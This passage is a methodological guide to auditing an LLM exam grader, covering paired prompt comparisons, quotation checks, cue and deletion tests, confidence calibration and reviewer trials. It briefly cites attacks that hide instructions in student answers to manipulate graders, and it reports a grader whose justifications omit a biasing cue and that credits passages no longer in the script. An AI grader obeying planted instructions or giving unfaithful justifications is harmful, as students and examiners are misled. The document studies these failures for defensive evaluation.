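Only the 110 verdicts where one prompt succeeded and the other failed help to choose between them. The structured prompt corrected 60 and spoiled 50. If the prompts were equally good, each of these verdicts would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

z = (60 − 50) / √(60 + 50) ≈ 0.95

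Chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so the batch doesn't establish a gain. The prompts may still differ, since the 95% interval runs from about 1 percentage point worse to 3 points better. The school would need about 8,600 verdicts, from more than 1,700 scripts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 percentage point.

The test also treats the verdicts as independent, although five come from each script. If the structured prompt leads the model to misread one sentence, several verdicts may change together. With a correlation of 0.3 between changes in the same script, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and z falls to 0.64.

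An apparently significant result can disappear once this kind of clustering is taken into account. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a much cheaper classifier judged 75 chatbot replies on eight criteria. Gemini alone was right on 59 verdicts and the classifier alone on 37, a significant difference if the verdicts are treated as independent (p = 0.032). When the two are compared reply by reply, Gemini was ahead on 25, behind on 17 and level on 33, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.28).

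Rao and Callison-Burch added five worked examples to a prompt for grading chemistry answers. The examples corrected 54 of 819 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong, which would give a z of 2.4 if the verdicts were independent. Because each answer contributed several verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch didn't claim that the gain was significant.

The simplest remedy is to count the scripts on which each prompt did better and apply the same test to those counts. The school could instead resample whole scripts, although Arawjo advises against this with fewer than 100 items because the intervals tend to be too narrow. A third option is a mixed-effects regression, which gives each item its own baseline. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used one to compare ways of reducing bias in LLM judges.

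If the school tried several structured prompts and kept the best, it should have chosen that prompt using scripts outside the audit. Corsi and colleagues, for example, chose their prompts on 20% of the essays and reported accuracy on the remaining 80%.

### Crediting an effect to one requirement

Even a clear gain in step 1 wouldn't show what caused it, because the structured prompt differs from the plain one in three ways: the quotations, the stated confidence and the grade ban. Switching each on or off in every combination gives eight prompts. The effect of requiring quotations is the average difference between the four prompts that require them and the otherwise identical four that don't.

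Adding each requirement to the plain prompt doesn't show whether it helps in the structured prompt. Suppose that requiring quotations in the plain prompt raises the number of correct verdicts from 810 to 830, but removing that requirement from the structured prompt leaves the number unchanged at 820. Quotations then improve the plain prompt's results but not those of the grader the school plans to use.

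The school can't switch off the criterion verdicts, because it would then have nothing to count. It can instead use total marks to test the requirement for verdicts, by comparing the model's overall mark with a total that code computes from the verdicts.

The eight prompts must be identical in every other respect. Corsi and colleagues wrote one fixed text for each option, kept the order of the prompt's parts and the output format the same, and graded every essay in a fresh call. They note that their conclusions apply only to the wording they tested.

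The wording of a prompt can greatly increase a model's grading error. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. Human graders differed from each other by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. Adding a three-sentence "harsh teaching assistant" instruction raised the average error of 14 of 17 open-weight models to at least 8 points.

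They then tested each sentence separately on three of these models. Calling the model harsh had little effect. Telling it never to give partial credit for code that doesn't run made two of the models give nearly every student zero. The instruction to award "the minimum defensible score" did more harm to the third model's grading.

On a machine-learning exam, the same instruction made ten of the 17 models less accurate, but it improved the accuracy of the other seven by offsetting their generous marking.

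Removing part of a prompt can also improve it. When *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) dropped the detailed criterion descriptions from an essay-scoring prompt, agreement with human scores (QWK) rose from 0.485 to 0.566.

### Step 2: check the quotations

With the structured prompt, the grader returned a quotation for 880 verdicts and "no passage found" for the other 120. Software finds 871 of the 880 quotations in the students' scripts. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-ended legal answers, argues that a quotation that fails this check is the grading system's error and that the student should never lose credit for it. The school should rerun the nine verdicts whose quotations failed the check or give them to a teacher.

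Confirming that a quotation exists is only the most basic check. To check relevance and support, two teachers read a random 100 of the quotations in context, without knowing which verdicts were right. They judge 93 relevant and 78 sufficient to support the verdict. The sample is small, so the true share of supporting quotations could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 85%.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
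|---|---|---|
| Quotation supports the verdict | 71 | 7 |
| Quotation doesn't support it | 11 | 11 |

A careful reviewer has a good chance of catching the 11 wrong verdicts with poor quotations. The seven wrong verdicts with convincing quotations are more dangerous, because a reviewer who reads only the evidence map will probably accept them. Reviewers will also spend time on the 11 right verdicts with poor quotations, and may wrongly overturn some of them.

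The two teachers also check 30 of the 120 "no passage found" verdicts, which means reading the whole script each time.

### Step 3: test what the verdicts depend on

The cue and deletion tests use 40 of the scripts. For the cue test, the school adds a line saying that the writer is in the top set. It grades each script five times with the line and five times without it, and takes the most common verdict on each criterion. The added line raises the total for 12 scripts, lowers it for 2 and leaves 26 unchanged. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about 1 test in 77.

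None of the justifications mentions the set. The school can avoid this problem by removing such information before grading.

For the deletion test, the school takes 100 "met" verdicts and removes the words the model cited for each. The verdict changes to "not met" in 62 cases. Removing a different passage of similar length changes only 9 verdicts, so the cited words evidently mattered to many of the verdicts.

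A teacher then reads the 38 altered scripts that the model still marks as "met". In 21 of them, the student makes the same point elsewhere. In the other 17, nothing left in the script meets the criterion, so the model is giving credit for something that is no longer there.

Nagl recommends deciding in advance how much each alteration may change the score. Otherwise it's easy to explain away an awkward result.

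### Step 4: examine the confidence figures

The model stated only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 747 | 153 | 83% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 73 | 27 | 73% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.121. The AUC is 0.53, so the confidence scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing.

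Recalibrating the confidence scores to 0.83 and 0.73 brings the ECE to 0 but doesn't change which 100 verdicts a teacher would check. Those 100 contain 27 of the 180 errors, compared with an expected 18 in a random 100, and the other 153 errors go unchecked.

Even after recalibration, the Brier score of 0.147 barely beats the 0.148 from stating 0.82 for every verdict.

An ECE of exactly 0 is also unrealistically low, because the school measured the error on the same verdicts it used to set the new figures. It should set them on half the scripts and test them on the other half. Thresholds should also be chosen and tested on separate data. In one test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, an LLM took over whenever a classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. The combination beat the best single judge by 0.6 points when the threshold was chosen on the test data, but did 0.9 points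 worse than that judge when the threshold was chosen on separate data.

The school may find more errors by choosing which verdicts to check by criterion instead of by confidence. Suppose 80 of the 180 errors are on the fifth criterion, clarity of explanation. Checking 100 of its 200 verdicts at random would find about 40 errors, compared with 27 using the confidence figures. If the confidence figures add nothing to a simple rule like this, the school can drop the figures. Corsi and colleagues collected confidence figures from their models, found them uninformative on the first set of essays and left them out of the analysis.

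### Step 5: compare reviewers with and without the structured output

Ten teachers who took no part in the earlier steps review the model's verdicts. Each reviews 20 scripts with the verdicts alone and 20 others with the quotations and confidence figures as well. They always have the full script and the same amount of time. Together they cover all 200 scripts once in each condition.

Each teacher works in both conditions because graders differ so much. Among Habibullah and colleagues' ten pairs of human graders, the average disagreement within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. For the same reason, the school should compare each teacher's two results instead of treating the 2,000 reviewed verdicts as independent.

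| | Verdicts alone | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts corrected, out of 180 | 54 | 72 |
| Right verdicts overturned, out of 820 | 41 | 33 |
| Verdicts right after review | 833 | 859 |

The full output appears to help overall, but it makes wrong verdicts harder to spot when they come with a convincing quotation. In step 2, 7 of the 18 wrong verdicts had one, which suggests about 70 in the whole batch. The teachers correct 21 of those 70 when they see only the verdicts and 9 when they see the full output. Of the other 110 wrong verdicts, they correct 33 with the verdicts alone and 63 with the full output. The school should therefore have reviewers mark some scripts without the map.

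This comparison can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the confidence figures. A third condition, with quotations but no confidence figures, would do that. A fourth, in which teachers mark without model output, would show whether reviewing that output is better than ordinary marking in the same time.

### Seven safeguards for legal exams

Nagl proposes seven safeguards for an LLM that grades legal exams against a rubric. The audit covers some of them.

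| Safeguard | Place in the audit |
|---|---|
| A rubric written for the task, fixed before grading, that gives credit for arguments | Taken for granted |
| A quotation for every credit, with a software check that it exists | Step 2 |
| Test answers with known outcomes | Partly step 3 |
| Repeated runs, to measure how much grades vary with the run, the rubric version and the model | Missing |
| Calibration against blind, independent human grades | Steps 1 and 4 |
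| An examiner who decides every grade, with doubtful cases flagged | Steps 4 and 5 test whether the flags and the review work |
| A log of versions, prompts, quotations, checks and human changes | Missing |

Running test answers takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before step 1. An empty answer, an off-topic one and a copy of the question should score close to zero, and a model answer should score high. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges gave an empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the reference sheet 99% of the marks on average. Attempts to manipulate the grader are a harder test. Nagl cites a study in which attacks that hid instructions in the answer succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time.

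The school could grade 40 scripts five times with each combination of two rubric versions and two models, for 800 gradings in all. If marks vary nearly as much between models or rubric versions as they do between students, the grader isn't ready to use.

The audit can't detect a poor rubric, because the teachers and the model both used it. A good rubric doesn't guarantee sound grades either. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three AI-written judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

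The log matters because the results apply to a particular model, prompt and rubric. In a study that Nagl cites, model updates shifted the severity of LLM judges' marking by up to 133 points out of 1,000. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reran a benchmark with new judge configurations and found that earlier failures didn't recur, so bad results, like good ones, may not carry over. The school should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model. It should also test several questions before relying on the grader for new ones, since all 200 scripts answer the same question.

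The audit also includes two checks that Nagl's seven safeguards don't. The first is a comparison with a plainer prompt, without which a school could adopt all seven safeguards and not learn whether the structure improved the verdicts. The second is the deletion test, which checks whether the grader relied on the passage it quoted. One of Nagl's test answers is similar, in that the student must lose credit when a decisive reason is removed. But the examiner chooses what to remove, so the result only shows whether the grader responds to what matters.

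Nagl's rule for flagging cases fits the result of step 4, because it sends answers to the examiner for reasons other than low confidence, such as a contradiction, an unforeseen line of argument or a mark near the pass mark. Nagl also says that no one has yet tested whether examiners catch wrong grades given with high confidence. The school could test this in step 5 by counting corrections separately for the 153 wrong verdicts at 0.95.

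### What each check supports

| Check | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers with known outcomes | The grader handles those cases | Ordinary answers and new forms of manipulation |
| Repeated runs | The marks are reliable | Mistakes that the grader makes every time |
| Paired comparison of prompts | The structured prompt gives more right verdicts on this question | Which requirement produced the gain |
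| One requirement at a time | That requirement, as worded, improves the verdicts | Other wordings, models and exams |
| Software search for quotations | The student wrote the quoted words | Whether they bear on the criterion or support the verdict |
| Teachers' reading of quotations | Reviewers can check most verdicts from the map | Contrary passages that the map omits, and what produced the verdict |
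| Cue test | That cue has little effect on the verdicts | Every cue the school didn't try |
| Deletion test | The cited words affected many of the verdicts | What else affected them |
| Calibration on separate scripts | The confidence figures match the share of right verdicts | Whether they help to find the wrong ones |
| Discrimination | Lower figures point reviewers towards errors | Errors made with high confidence |
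| Comparison of reviewers | Teachers correct more mistakes with the full output, in the time allowed | Which part of the output helped, and how teachers review under a normal workload |
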